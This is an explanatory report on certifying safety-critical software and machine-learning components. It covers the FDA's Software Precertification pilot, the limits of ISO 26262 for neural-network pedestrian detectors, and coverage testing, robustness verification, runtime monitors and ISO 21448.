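For automated driving, European authorities audit the manufacturer's safety management system, as required by both the EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles and the UN regulation adopted in June 2026. The authority, or a technical service working for it, examines how the company identifies hazards, controls changes and monitors its vehicles after sale. It also assesses the safety case or safety concept for the particular vehicle, and the vehicle undergoes tests.

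The driving audit supplements the tests of the vehicle, whereas a good company rating from EASA reduces the checks on an aviation product. Passing the audit does not allow a carmaker to approve its own vehicles. If the company or the vehicle stops meeting the rules, the authority can withdraw the vehicle's type approval, which ends sales of new vehicles, and can require the company to fix those already on the road.

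There is little experience with these audits so far. Countries have six months to object to a new UN regulation before it can enter into force, so nobody could hold an approval under the June regulation by early December 2026.

ISO 26262 lets the company choose its safety assessor but sets how independent that assessor must be. For an ASIL C function, such as the emergency braking in the earlier example, the assessor must come from outside the team and report to a different direct superior. For ASIL D, the assessor must be independent of the responsible department in management, resources and authority to release the product. The reviewer of the hazard analysis needs this higher degree of independence whatever the ASIL. Otherwise, a team that rated a hazard too low would also get a less independent reviewer.

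Even the highest degree of independence does not require an assessor from an outside firm. An employee in another department can qualify, although she and the developers depend on the same company's sales. She can recommend that managers reject the product, but she cannot withdraw an official approval.

American carmakers certify their own cars, and nobody approves the company either, so NHTSA has no certificate to withdraw. It tests cars and investigates complaints and defects. Its main powers are to order recalls and seek fines.

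### Why the FDA tried to certify companies

All these authorities assume to some degree that a well-run company makes safer products. From 2017 to 2022, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, ran its Software Precertification pilot to examine whether appraising a company could replace part of the review of each product.

The FDA proposed to appraise a software company once, monitor it afterwards and ask for less paperwork about each product, because a full review before each release would slow down improvements and repairs. According to its working model for the scheme, *Software Precertification Program* (2019), hardware makers change their products every few months to years, while software developers do so every few weeks to months. Low-risk products from a precertified company might go on sale without any review.

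More than 100 companies expressed interest, and the FDA selected nine, ranging from start-ups to multinationals: Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus, Roche, Samsung, Tidepool and Verily. The companies agreed to receive visits, describe their quality systems and share the measures they used to develop, test and maintain software.

The FDA explains in its final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), that it limited the pilot to nine companies because of an unrelated law. Under that law, a federal agency needs approval from the White House budget office before it asks ten or more people or companies the same questions.

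### How the appraisals worked

The FDA judged each company against five "excellence principles".

| Principle | What the company had to demonstrate |
|---|---|
| Product quality | Excellent development, testing and maintenance |
| Patient safety | A safe experience for patients, with their safety a critical factor in every decision |
| Clinical responsibility | Responsible clinical evaluation, with proper attention to labelling and to how people use the product |
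| Cybersecurity responsibility | Active protection against security problems, in cooperation with users and other companies |
| Proactive culture | Active monitoring of products, attention to users' needs and continuous learning |

Under the FDA's planned precertification scheme, a company could choose which business units to put forward, because practices may differ widely within a large firm. Clinical Research News' *FDA Exploring New Approach To Software Oversight* (2019) describes two levels of precertification. Level 1 was tied to low risk and open to organisations with little or no experience of delivering software. Level 2 was tied to low or moderate risk and required extensive experience and a proven record. A merger, a reorganisation, a move into a new area of medicine or a recurring safety problem could lead to another appraisal.

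The early visits lasted two days, according to Mezher (2018), *Companies Reflect on First Steps in Digital Health Pre-Cert Program*. By 2019 an appraisal took three to four days. The appraisal team included at least one expert each in software, clinical questions, product review, compliance and business operations. The team and the company chose representative products together, and the team followed the work on them from start to finish. Company staff had to show figures indicating that a process worked and explain how they had used them to make decisions.

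In the final report, the FDA distinguishes three stages of maturity. At the first, a company can show that it followed its written procedures. At the second, it also measures the results and uses the figures to support safety. At the third, it can identify specific occasions when it improved a process or product because of those figures. The FDA found evidence of results more informative than a review of procedures alone. This finding is also useful to other certifiers, since much process evidence belongs to the first stage.

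### The 250 indicators

The FDA collected more than 250 indicators and metrics, including the ones companies used to monitor themselves and others from the literature, a public workshop and written comments. Many overlapped because companies used different names and formulas for similar things. The FDA sorted them into nine categories: complaints, data quality, defects, device activations and user adherence, regression testing, releases, rollbacks (returns to an earlier version after an update has caused trouble), services, and security.

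One indicator of defects measures how well repairs last:

success rate = (defects resolved − defects reopened) / defects resolved

If a company resolves 200 defects and has to reopen ten, its rate of successful fixes is 95%. Another indicator is the number of confirmed defects per thousand lines of code, and a third is the number of complaints per unit sold.

Such figures can help a company notice when its own work is getting worse, but they are harder to use for comparing companies. The rate of complaints falls if users find it difficult to complain. A company could reduce the share of its product's reported defects that are critical, one of the listed indicators, by reporting more trivial defects without fixing any critical ones. The 95% success rate does not show whether the ten reopened defects affect the colour of a button or the detection of a heart attack. An appraiser would therefore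 need to know how the company collects its numbers and how dangerous the remaining defects are.

### The favourable result of 2019

In its test plan, *Software Precertification Program* (2019), the FDA proposed two kinds of test. The first would use applications that the agency had already reviewed in full. Staff would extract product-specific information, such as intended use and clinical results, and leave out material about the company's general practices. Reviewers would then try to make a decision using the shorter file and an appraisal of the company.

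The FDA carried out these retrospective reviews in the first half of 2019. Reviewers generally reported that they could make a decision from the shorter file and the appraisal summary. In its mid-year update, the FDA (2019) concluded that the test had met its objectives and that the file and summary together could be enough for a review before sale.

This result is much weaker support for precertification than it seemed, because the FDA's own team wrote the mock appraisal summary from its site visits and public comments. The reviewers were in effect told that the company was excellent, then asked whether they had enough information. Their answers may show that they could work with such a file, but they don't show that an appraisal can tell a good company from a bad one. The update also omits the number of applications and reviewers involved and how often the mock decisions matched the original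 ones.

Medtech Insight's *2019 Will Be Testing Period For US FDA's Novel Pre-Cert Paradigm* (2019) mentions a critic who thought the update had left two critical questions unanswered: whether the programme met the FDA's own requirements, and whether it gave some companies an unfair advantage.

The FDA's 2022 report also described which appraisal formats had helped reviewers in the same reviews. They could use a short statement that the company was precertified, if they did not have to examine the matter further, or a detailed report that they read closely alongside the application. A summary of intermediate length raised more questions than it answered, especially for reviewers who had never seen an appraisal. Lenz (2022), in *FDA’s Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?*, points out that the detailed version might be as much work as the documents it was meant to replace. So the FDA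 could save effort mainly by trusting the appraisal outright, and for that it needed better evidence that appraisals were reliable.

### The prospective tests

The second kind of test used new applications and was better designed. The FDA would appraise a company, which would then submit a complete application as usual. Staff would build a shorter file from it and mask the rest. An independent team would try to reach a decision from the shorter file and could ask to see particular masked documents. The FDA would then base its official decision on the complete application, so the test put no patients at risk. Comparing the two reviews could show what the masked documents had contributed.

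The criterion for success was much weaker. The FDA would consider its model confirmed once the framework stayed the same over several applications. But people can stop changing a framework because they are satisfied with it, whether or not it identifies unsafe products. The plan also stated in advance that, by the end, the FDA "will have demonstrated" that the new process satisfied the legal requirements.

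An early test case for the FDA's Software Precertification Program was a new application from Pear Therapeutics, according to RAPS, a society of regulatory specialists. By September 2020 the results were less encouraging than the year before. In *Developing the Software Precertification Program* (2020), the FDA reported that documents linking the clinical evaluation, intended use and product performance were essential for review. The masked information that reviewers needed to reach a comparable outcome varied, and the FDA was still trying to find out why.

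The FDA had also looked for measures it could use to track a product after sale. Companies had plenty of data on how people used their software, how it performed and how quickly staff dealt with safety risks, but measures of whether patients' health had improved were harder to find. This was a considerable gap, because the FDA has to establish that a device is effective as well as safe.

The pandemic led the FDA to try remote appraisals, for which companies sent evidence in advance. In 2020 it called these a viable alternative to a visit of several days. Its final assessment was slightly more cautious, saying that remote appraisals were valuable but that in-person ones had gone into considerably more depth.

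### The conclusion of 2022

In its final report, published in September 2022, the FDA found that it could reuse information about a company's development process across several of the company's products. But it was not ready to name even a group of low-risk devices for which an appraisal alone would be enough. It also concluded that appraisals could not replace device-specific reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity "for all moderate-risk devices". Some moderate-risk devices might therefore not need such reviews, but the FDA did not identify any. It considered the reviews particularly valuable for novel and higher-risk devices.

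This conclusion can be reconciled with the 2019 result because the reviewers in 2019 still had the product's clinical information. Their favourable answers supported leaving out general documents about the company, and the 2022 report still supports that to some extent. Neither result supports approving a moderate-risk product without looking at how it performs.

An app that detects irregular heartbeats from a wrist sensor may miss many cases in patients whose hands shake, even if its maker reviews every line of code and fixes faults within a day. Good development practices make it more likely that the company will test the app on such patients, but only testing can show how well it works for them. Security can also depend on details of the product, such as which other devices it connects to.

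Lenz thinks the report may confirm that moderate-risk devices need a review before sale even when the company has passed an appraisal stricter than the ordinary quality rules. This seems fair, although the pilot was too small to prove it.

### Legal obstacles and missing evidence

The FDA said it ended the scheme mainly because of limits on its legal powers, and several of the difficulties were in fact legal. It called the scheme impractical under current law and said a new approach would need legislation.

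The FDA could not demand information beyond what the law already required, so it depended on what companies volunteered. It also had to fit the pilot into an existing procedure. In its regulatory framework, *Software Precertification Program* (2019), it chose the De Novo process, a route to market for new types of device with low to moderate risk. McCarty (2019), in *FDA falls back to de novo path for software pre-cert*, presents this choice as a response to critics who had called the original proposal "extralegal".

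When the FDA classifies a new device through the De Novo process, it sets conditions that also apply to later devices of the same type, whoever makes them. This created a further problem for the pilot, because conditions written for an appraised company would have applied to competitors that had never joined. The FDA also could not try its approach on a broad sample of devices.

Congress could remove these obstacles, but a new law would not supply the missing evidence. The FDA started its appraisals without fixed criteria or indicators so that it would not restrict the design too early. It later found that the results were less specific than a regulator would need for a decision, and it struggled to combine the information from different companies into a repeatable method. According to the test plan, a high correlation between excellence in the organisation and in the individual product would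 support the use of appraisals. The final report gives no such correlation, and the FDA published no comparison between a company's appraisal and the later safety of its products.

Legal limits contributed to the thin evidence, because the cap of nine companies and the De Novo route left the FDA with few devices to study. But letting the FDA appraise 100 companies would have helped only if the agency had first decided what to measure.

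### How far the pilot applies to other machines

The choice of companies limits what anyone can conclude from the project, because all nine had volunteered and the FDA had considered their record of quality when it selected them. A proper test of an appraisal would include some badly run companies, to see whether the appraisers noticed, and would follow the products of both well-run and badly run companies for several years. According to RAPS (2018), Bakul Patel, who led the work at the FDA, later regretted the word "pilot" and thought "development program" a better description. As a development program, the project did reasonably well, since it produced a method of appraisal, a long list of indicators and some knowledge of their shortcomings.

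The pilot also covered only software that was not part of a medical machine. An app that analyses heart recordings could qualify, but the built-in software of an insulin pump could not. The FDA hoped to include such software later but never did. One argument for precertification was that developers can repair software quickly after sale. That argument is weaker for a machine that acts on the body, and weaker still for a car or an aircraft. An insulin pump can also fail through a blocked tube, a worn motor or a bad sensor reading, and an overdose can do harm before developers can send out an update.

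For a driverless car, the nearest equivalent of clinical performance is probably how well the car detects and avoids people on real roads. If the FDA's conclusion applies to driverless cars, auditing the manufacturer could reduce repeated checks of its general procedures, but the authority would still need to examine that performance for each system. The pilot offers no direct evidence about this.

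The FDA has continued to look for ways to reduce repeated reviews. Since the end of 2022, US law has let it approve some planned changes to a product in advance, but it does so as part of that product's review. In 2023 it issued guidance on a voluntary programme in which outside appraisers assess how mature a device maker's practices are. Some of the participants' dealings with the agency can be simpler, but their products still need approval. The FDA has not brought back precertification. In July 2026 its page on the *Digital Health Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* still described the pilot as complete and a new approach as requiring a change in the law.

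## Studies of where the standards do not fit learned components

Even a manufacturer that deserves an authority's trust can follow a standard that prescribes the wrong work. Several groups of researchers have therefore compared existing standards with how engineers develop learned components, often using a pedestrian-detection network as the example.

### How much of ISO 26262 still applies

In *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki examined the ten parts of the car standard and found five areas where a learned component needs different treatment from a program: hazards, faults, the use of training data in place of a specification, the share of the system that is learned, and the prescribed software techniques.

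The standard's software part lists 75 techniques, of which 34 concern single units of software. The researchers sorted those 34 by whether they work unchanged for a learned component, work after adaptation, or do not apply. Testing at boundary values works unchanged because the tester needs only inputs and outputs. A walk-through, in which colleagues read the implementation, needs adapting because nobody can read a neural network like code. A rule against reusing variable names has no equivalent. About 40% of the unit-level techniques, or roughly 14, did not apply. Most of the highly recommended techniques that work unchanged are for the lower ASILs, where safety depends least on these techniques.

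Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, then assessed every requirement in the software part, which by their count lists 83 methods. They asked how much of the checking survives if a component has no specification, or if people cannot interpret its inner workings. For each ASIL they calculated

score = total weight of the methods still usable / total weight of all methods

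where a recommended method weighs 1 and a highly recommended one weighs 2. The table shows averages over the four ASILs. Verification here means examining the design and the code, and testing means running the software.

| Condition | Verification | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the implementation | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Full specification, but people cannot interpret the implementation | 0.26 | 0.97 |

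A pedestrian-detecting network usually has both problems. Salay and Czarnecki give no combined score, but a method that fails under either problem also fails when both are present. At most 0.26 of the verification methods and 0.52 of the testing methods would therefore remain. These scores measure the loss of methods rather than the effect on safety. Losing a naming rule probably matters much less than losing code inspection, and the weights of 1 and 2 only partly reflect that difference.

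Both studies used the 2011 edition of ISO 26262, so their exact counts may not hold for the current edition, but the basic approach is the same. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes the current edition as fault-oriented.

Delseny and colleagues, a group of 28 contributors from 11 organisations including Airbus, Renault and the French railway company SNCF, started instead from the objectives of certification. They worked out which properties a learned component would need and why those properties are hard to demonstrate. They considered only supervised learning (learning from labelled examples) that ends before the system enters service, which excludes networks that keep learning in the car. They identified seven main challenges: estimating error probabilities, resilience, writing a specification, data quality,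 explainability, robustness and verifiability.

In *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021) searched seven databases for work from January 2015 to September 2020, with an emphasis on transport, and kept 217 papers. They sorted the papers into robustness, uncertainty, explainability, verification, safe reinforcement learning (where a system learns by trial and error) and direct proposals for certification. Researchers had mostly studied these topics separately and on a narrow range of datasets and models. Tambon and colleagues concluded that there was not yet a method for certifying learned software.

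ISO has since published guidance on AI in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, partly to fill these gaps. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) identifies a remaining gap. The guidance assumes that someone has converted the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into targets for the learned component, such as a maximum error rate. According to the paper, this assumption fails for Level 3 cars, which drive themselves in some conditions but may prompt a person to take over. Without such targets, an engineer could measure precisely how often a detector misses pedestrians and still not know whether that rate is acceptable.

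### What counts as a pedestrian

ISO 26262 assumes that engineers can state completely what a component must do and check each stage of the design against that statement. Salay and Czarnecki show how this assumption fails for recognising pedestrians. Having two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, suitably connected and upright, is a sufficient condition for being a pedestrian, but it leaves out a person in a wheelchair or with one arm hidden behind a parked car. Being less than eight feet tall is a necessary condition, but most dustbins also meet it. Such definitions also rely on words like "leg" and "torso", which are no easier to define for a computer than "pedestrian".

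Engineers can still write a partial specification. One useful kind of rule lists changes to an image that should not affect the detector's output. If *F* is the detector and *g* shifts an image one pixel to the right, then *F*(*g*(image)) should equal *F*(image). Similar rules could cover snow or a change of season. A specification can also use context. Salay and Czarnecki mention that a figure in a shop window may be a mannequin. A carmaker would have to apply that rule carefully, since the US braking tests require a car to stop for mannequins.

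Training data has to supply whatever the partial specification leaves out. For example, a worker labelling images may have to decide whether a cyclist pushing a bicycle counts as a pedestrian. Her answer partly determines what the car will do, much as a written requirement would, but the standards' rules for reviewing requirements were not written for labels. A thorough review of a million labels would be possible, since at five seconds per image it would take one person about 1,400 hours, or 35 working weeks.

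Such a review would find wrong labels, but it couldn't show how missing images would have changed what the network learned. Salay and Czarnecki point out that dangerous situations are often rare and so may be under-represented even in a representative training set. They also reject the idea that training amounts to verification, because training only fits the network to the examples it was given. They would replace the demand for a complete specification with the strongest partial specification the team can write and a specification of the data. A reviewer could then at least question omissions from the data, such as a lack of wheelchairs.

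### Full code coverage from one image

In the emergency-braking example, an auditor could trace Requirement 17 to a line of code and back. For a detector, she can trace "detect pedestrians" only to the whole file of weights, the numbers set by training. Backward tracing therefore can't expose unwanted behaviour as it exposed the leftover pump routine. For example, a network might have learned to respond to the stripes of a crosswalk instead of the person on it, and would still pass every test on a crosswalk. Salay and Czarnecki would require an analysis of why each test passed or failed, but that depends on being able to interpret the network.

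Coverage reports don't fill this gap, as a very small network shows. Its input is two numbers, the brightness of a figure (*f*) and of the background behind it (*b*), from 0 for black to 1 for white:

```
light = max(0, f - b)
dark  = max(0, b - f)
score = w1 * light + w2 * dark
```

The first two lines are the network's two neurons. Training sets the weights `w1` and `w2`, and the car reports a pedestrian if the score is above 0.3. Suppose almost everyone in the training images wore light clothes, and training produced `w1 = 1` and `w2 = 0`.

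| Test image | *f* | *b* | light | dark | score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light coat at night | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | detected |
| Dark coat, bright wall | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | missed |
| Grey coat at dusk | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | missed |

The light-coat test runs all three lines, so the coverage tool reports 100% after this one test. Branch coverage would also be complete, even if a programmer had written `max` with an "if", because one difference is positive and the other is negative. But the network misses everyone in dark clothes. The coverage tool doesn't reveal this because the missing rule is a zero in the data, whereas a conventional program would probably have a separate line or condition for dark clothes, which the tool could show was untested.

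In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) measured code coverage on 15 networks that recognised images, steered cars or detected malicious files. Ten randomly chosen inputs covered every line of code for all 15 networks, and a single input was enough for most of them.

### Errors without faults, and the effects of retraining

The small network misses the dark coat even though its code is correct and its hardware works. ISO 26262 largely leaves such errors to a companion standard, ISO 21448. Delseny and colleagues describe three sources of error inherent in learning. The chosen type of model may be unable to represent the right answer, the training data are only a sample of the world, and the training procedure may stop at a solution that isn't the best available. A careful team can reduce all three but can't find and remove them as it would a mistyped OR.

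Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki count a poor training set or network design as a fault. Because its effect is a wrong output, they think the existing analysis of failures still applies. This works for a detector that misses people in dark coats because its training set lacked images of them, since a reviewer could identify the missing images as the fault. It works less well for a detector trained on good data that still misses one person in a thousand for no identifiable reason.

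The standard's testing clause is also difficult to apply in practice. Salay and Czarnecki read it as treating every failed software test as serious and requiring careful assessment, whatever the ASIL. If a detector is right on 99% of 10,000 test images, the team would have to assess 100 failures, most of which could not be fixed by correcting a line of code.

The team can retrain the network, but this may change its answers to other images. Suppose engineers add pictures of dark coats to the training data, and retraining produces the weights `w1 = 0.4` and `w2 = 0.9`. The dark coat now scores 0.63, so the car detects it. The light coat's score has fallen from 0.7 to 0.28, so the car misses someone it used to detect, even though the code is unchanged.

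After retraining, an impact analysis can't limit retesting to a few modules, because the whole network is affected. Salay and colleagues add that even training on the same data can give a different result, and that two networks with similar behaviour may differ greatly inside, which makes it hard to reuse earlier safety assessments. They advise against training one network to turn camera images directly into steering commands, because it has no stable parts for an assessor to examine separately. Engineers can still rerun a complete set of test images automatically after each retraining, which would have caught the newly missed light coat if the set contained one.

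### Neuron coverage

Pei and colleagues proposed replacing code coverage with neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. In the small network, with a threshold of 0, the light coat activates one of the two neurons, so neuron coverage is 50%. To reach 100%, the tester has to find a figure darker than its background, and she then discovers the failure.

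Neuron coverage is harder to satisfy than code coverage. In the experiment with ten random inputs, it stayed below 34% for every network and below 4% for the three that steered cars. Pei and colleagues also built a tool that alters images to activate more neurons and make similar networks disagree. The tool found thousands of errors, including a network that correctly steered left on a bend but steered right, into the guardrail, when the image was slightly darkened.

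But many errors can remain even with full neuron coverage. If training had set both weights of the small network to 1, the light and dark coats would pass and activate both neurons, yet the grey coat would score only 0.2. In Pei and colleagues' results, the complete set of test PDFs activated every neuron in three malware detectors, but each detector still misclassified about 4% of the files.

It is also unclear how much of the tool's success was due to coverage. When Pei and colleagues made coverage one of the tool's goals, it found 10% to 14% fewer disagreements on handwritten digits, though they were more varied. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) attributes the faults found in such experiments mainly to the deliberate search for inputs that fool a network. A replication study, *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*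 (2022), found coverage-guided testing less effective than methods that directly calculate which changes to an input will fool the network.

For a certifier, the important question is whether test sets with higher coverage expose more faults. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) reports an experiment on six image networks. The researchers grouped similar misclassified images and counted each group as one fault. To check whether the groups represented distinct faults, they retrained two networks on most of the images in a group. Retraining corrected about two-thirds of the images held back from that group but less than a third of those in other groups, so the groups seem to reflect partly separate causes.

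They then drew 60 random test sets of each of five sizes and compared each set's neuron coverage with the number of faults it exposed. For four of the networks, only two of the 20 correlations were statistically significant, where chance alone would produce about one, and both were below 0.3. A measure of how varied the images were, calculated without looking inside the network, correlated somewhat more strongly with faults on the same four networks, at 0.25 to 0.39.

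The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) also reports weak correlations, in this case between coverage and robustness. The main contrary claim comes from *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021), which introduced a newer measure called NLC that records how widely the outputs of neurons vary and how they vary together. The paper reported a strong positive correlation between NLC and a test set's ability to reveal faults.

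Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, dispute both NLC and the evidence for it. NLC is based on variance, so adding tests can lower the score. For example, if two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100, but adding tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. The inventors' remedy is to count a test only if it raises the score, but then the order of the tests matters, and in Kim and colleagues' experiments it changed the result by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so a team can't use it to decide when to stop testing. Finally, Kim and colleagues object to the original evaluation's assumption that a more varied test set should always have higher coverage.

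*Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) gives a more favourable result. The researchers identified neurons that seemed linked to failures, then generated artificial inputs to activate them. The network generally failed more often on inputs that covered more of the pathways through these neurons. This could help an engineer find faults, but it does not help a certifier much, because the measure starts from suspected weak points and does not indicate how many others remain.

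The newest large study, *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026), is of language models, so it bears only indirectly on pedestrian detection. Inputs that caused errors raised coverage by only 0.32% more than inputs with added noise did. The coverage measures did reflect simple variety fairly well, in 26 or 30 of 33 configurations depending on the kind of variety, so a low score may be a useful warning that the test inputs are too similar. None of these experiments would justify a rule such as "a detector is safe once tests have activated 95% of its neurons".

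### Robustness verification

Robustness verification proves that a property holds for every input in a given region, so it doesn't depend on a sample of tests. For the light coat, the small network's score is *f* − *b*, or 0.7. If each brightness may change by at most 0.1, then *f* is at least 0.8 and *b* at most 0.3, so the score can't fall below 0.5. This proves that the detector will find the figure in all of the infinitely many images within that range.

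Checking whether a real network satisfies a property requires specialised tools. A typical tool calculates the range of outputs that each layer can produce and, if the final range is too wide to show whether the property holds, splits the problem into smaller cases. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes an annual contest between such tools. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a proof or a valid counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. Eight teams entered in 2025, and one later withdrew.

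The contest's 25 benchmarks indicate what the tools can attempt. The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks are at the small end, each with 300 hidden neurons and five input numbers. A property of these networks can cover a whole range of distances, angles and speeds, so a proof may be directly relevant to flight safety. VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights, is at the large end. It was in the extended track, for benchmarks that fewer than half of the participants had voted to put in the regular contest. Kaulen and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem.

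A typical property for an image network is that its answer stays the same if every pixel of a particular picture changes by no more than a small amount. The contest allowed at most six hours per benchmark, enough for 100 pictures at 3.6 minutes each. At that rate, a million pictures would take one computer almost seven years, or 100 computers about 25 days. A large manufacturer could afford that if the tools reached a result each time.

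The bigger limitation is that such a proof covers only the changes it specifies. The proof for the light coat doesn't extend to the grey coat, whose brightness is 0.4 lower. A proof about tiny changes to each pixel also wouldn't have covered the reflective strips in Kidd and Spivey's tests, which make part of the picture much brighter. Engineers can verify other changes if they can describe them mathematically, but nobody has a formula for all the ways people look at night. A robust network can also be consistently wrong. For example, the small network wrongly gives the dark coat a score of 0, and one can prove that the score stays at 0 when the brightness changes slightly.

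The certifier also has to trust the verification tool. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a mistaken proof may look exactly like a valid one. The manufacturer would therefore need evidence that the tool is reliable, as it does for a test tool that might miss a mistake. Robustness proofs are good evidence for small networks with a few meaningful inputs. For a pedestrian detector, they can rule out some kinds of instability, but they don't show that it recognises pedestrians.

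### Confining the network with a monitor

A manufacturer might avoid certifying the network itself by adding a monitor, a small conventional program that checks the network's outputs and overrides dangerous ones. The manufacturer would then develop the monitor to the full integrity level and treat the network as an untrusted part. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) presents such a monitor, called FAME, which checks a learned component against formal specifications while the system runs and keeps logs that link each verdict to a safety goal. The paper argues that this fits ISO 26262, which requires independent safety mechanisms able to detect a sufficient share of failures.

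A conventional monitor works best when engineers can define a dangerous output in numbers and a safe response is always available. For example, if a neural network in an insulin pump calculates each dose, a conventional limiter can block any dose above a maximum set by the doctor, regardless of how the network calculated it, and a short pause in delivery is usually safe. The limiter is still incomplete, because a dose below the maximum may be too much for someone who has just exercised.

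Salay and Czarnecki compare two requirements for cars. Engineers can't completely specify "detect all pedestrians within 10 metres", but they can specify "detect obstacles within 10 metres" and meet it with radar, laser sensors and ordinary code. A car that stops for all obstacles doesn't need to distinguish pedestrians from other obstacles. Salay and Czarnecki would go further and forbid machine learning wherever a programmed component can acceptably meet the safety requirement.

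Whether 10 metres is enough depends on speed. With a half-second delay and firm braking at 7 m/s², a car travelling at 30 km/h stops in about 9 metres, so the obstacle monitor could protect a slow shuttle. At 60 km/h the car needs about 28 metres, so the monitor would have to react to objects much further away and would make more false stops, for instance for steel plates and parked cars. It would also react too late to a child about to run off the pavement into the road, because she is not an obstacle in the car's path until she does so.

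Monitors are generally better at catching false alarms than missed pedestrians. A rule that pedestrians are less than eight feet tall can reject a lamp post that the network misclassified as a person, but it cannot detect a person the network missed. To catch that error, a monitor would have to recognise people itself, so its designers would face the original problem again.

Salay and colleagues suggest using several recognisers with different models and training data, and treating disagreement as a sign of possible failure. As with redundant sensors, this helps most if the failures are independent, but dark clothes and poor light are likely to affect all the recognisers. If two recognisers each miss one pedestrian in 1,000, and one fails in 10% of the cases where the other does, both miss one pedestrian in 10,000, 100 times as many as if their failures were independent. The manufacturer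 would have to measure this overlap, since different training data alone don't guarantee independence.

A monitor can also detect unfamiliar inputs rather than wrong answers. Salay and Czarnecki mention novelty detection, which would trigger an emergency response when an image differs too much from what the designers expected. The response must be safe in the situation at hand. A warehouse robot can stop, but stopping may be dangerous for a car in a motorway tunnel and is impossible for an aircraft in flight, so these need a way to continue safely without the network.

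## Standards and rules written for learned components

Standards bodies and regulators have mostly responded to these mismatches by adding new documents without replacing the old ones. A carmaker still applies ISO 26262 to the computer that runs a pedestrian detector and to the ordinary code around it. The newer documents, most of them voluntary, cover data and training, hazards that arise without a fault, the argument that the system is safe, and changes after approval.

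| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Hazards without faults in road vehicles | Published in 2022; voluntary |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | Published in December 2024; voluntary |
| EASA's concept paper on AI | Machine learning in aviation | Latest issue June 2026; guidance |
| EASA's first AI rules | The same | Proposed in November 2025; not yet adopted |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Developing learned components for aviation | Still a draft in 2025 |
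| UL 4600 | Safety cases for autonomous vehicles | Third edition published in 2023; voluntary |
| AMLAS | Safety cases for learned components | Published in 2021; voluntary |
| FDA guidance on change control plans | Planned changes to medical AI | Final since December 2024, reissued in August 2025; the law behind it has been in force since 2022 |

### Hazards that arise without a fault

ISO 21448 covers cars that behave dangerously even though every part works as designed. The cause may be a gap in the specification, such as a rule that leaves out wheelchairs, or a limit of a sensor or algorithm. Such a weakness usually causes harm only in particular circumstances, called triggering conditions. Low sun can be a triggering condition for a camera.

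Engineers sort driving scenarios by whether they know about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Confirm by testing | Reduce the risk until it is acceptable |
| Unknown | No action needed | Search for these scenarios so that they become known |

The reflective strips in Kidd and Spivey's tests illustrate this sorting. A pedestrian wearing the strips at night was an unknown hazardous scenario for the makers of the Honda and the Mazda, unless they had privately tested such clothing. The tests made it known. If the makers retrained the detector or added a sensor that clothing does not affect, and the car then stopped reliably, the scenario would be known but no longer hazardous. They could also exclude it by narrowing the operational design domain, though they can hardly limit a car to places where nobody wears reflective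 clothing.

To decide when the remaining risk is acceptable, the manufacturer sets a limit on harm and converts it into a limit on dangerous behaviour:

tolerable rate of dangerous behaviour = tolerable rate of harm / (P(someone is exposed) × P(nobody avoids the accident) × P(the accident causes harm))

Suppose a carmaker will tolerate one injury per 100 million kilometres from unnecessary hard braking. It estimates that another car is close behind in 10% of such stops, that the driver behind fails to avoid a collision in 20% of those cases, and that half the collisions injure someone. The three probabilities multiply to 0.01, so the car may brake hard unnecessarily at most once per million kilometres. If the driver behind fails to avoid a collision in 40% of cases, the limit becomes once per two million kilometres.

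ISO 21448 helps with learned components because testers can count false stops without defining a pedestrian. But the standard sets no tolerable rate of injury. The manufacturer chooses that rate and makes the estimates that convert it into a tolerable rate of false stops. The list of triggering conditions and the reasons behind it are process evidence. The new product evidence comes from testing known scenarios and from driving or simulation to find unknown ones.

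The search for triggering conditions has no obvious end. A team might find 30 new ones in its first 10,000 kilometres of driving and only one in its tenth 10,000. The drop could mean that few remain, or that the team kept driving the same roads. If all the driving took place in southern Spain, the drop would be little evidence of how many conditions remain to be found in snow.

### Data and training

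In aviation, EASA uses the term learning assurance for planned work that gives confidence in a learned component. The team has to show that it has found and corrected errors in the data and the training, and that the model performs well enough on inputs it has not seen. The work follows a W-shaped process instead of the usual V-shaped one, with extra steps in the middle for data and training. Flaherty's *Getting to trust AI*, a trade-magazine article on uncrewed vehicles, describes the main steps. A camera system that finds the runway during an approach could illustrate these steps.

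The team first writes requirements for the component, including the conditions in which it must work. For example, three levels of light, four kinds of weather and two runway surfaces give 24 combinations. A set of 24,000 images would average 1,000 per combination, but it might contain only 12 of a concrete runway in fog at dusk. The team therefore has to check the quality, volume and representativeness of the data, ideally before training to avoid doing the work twice.

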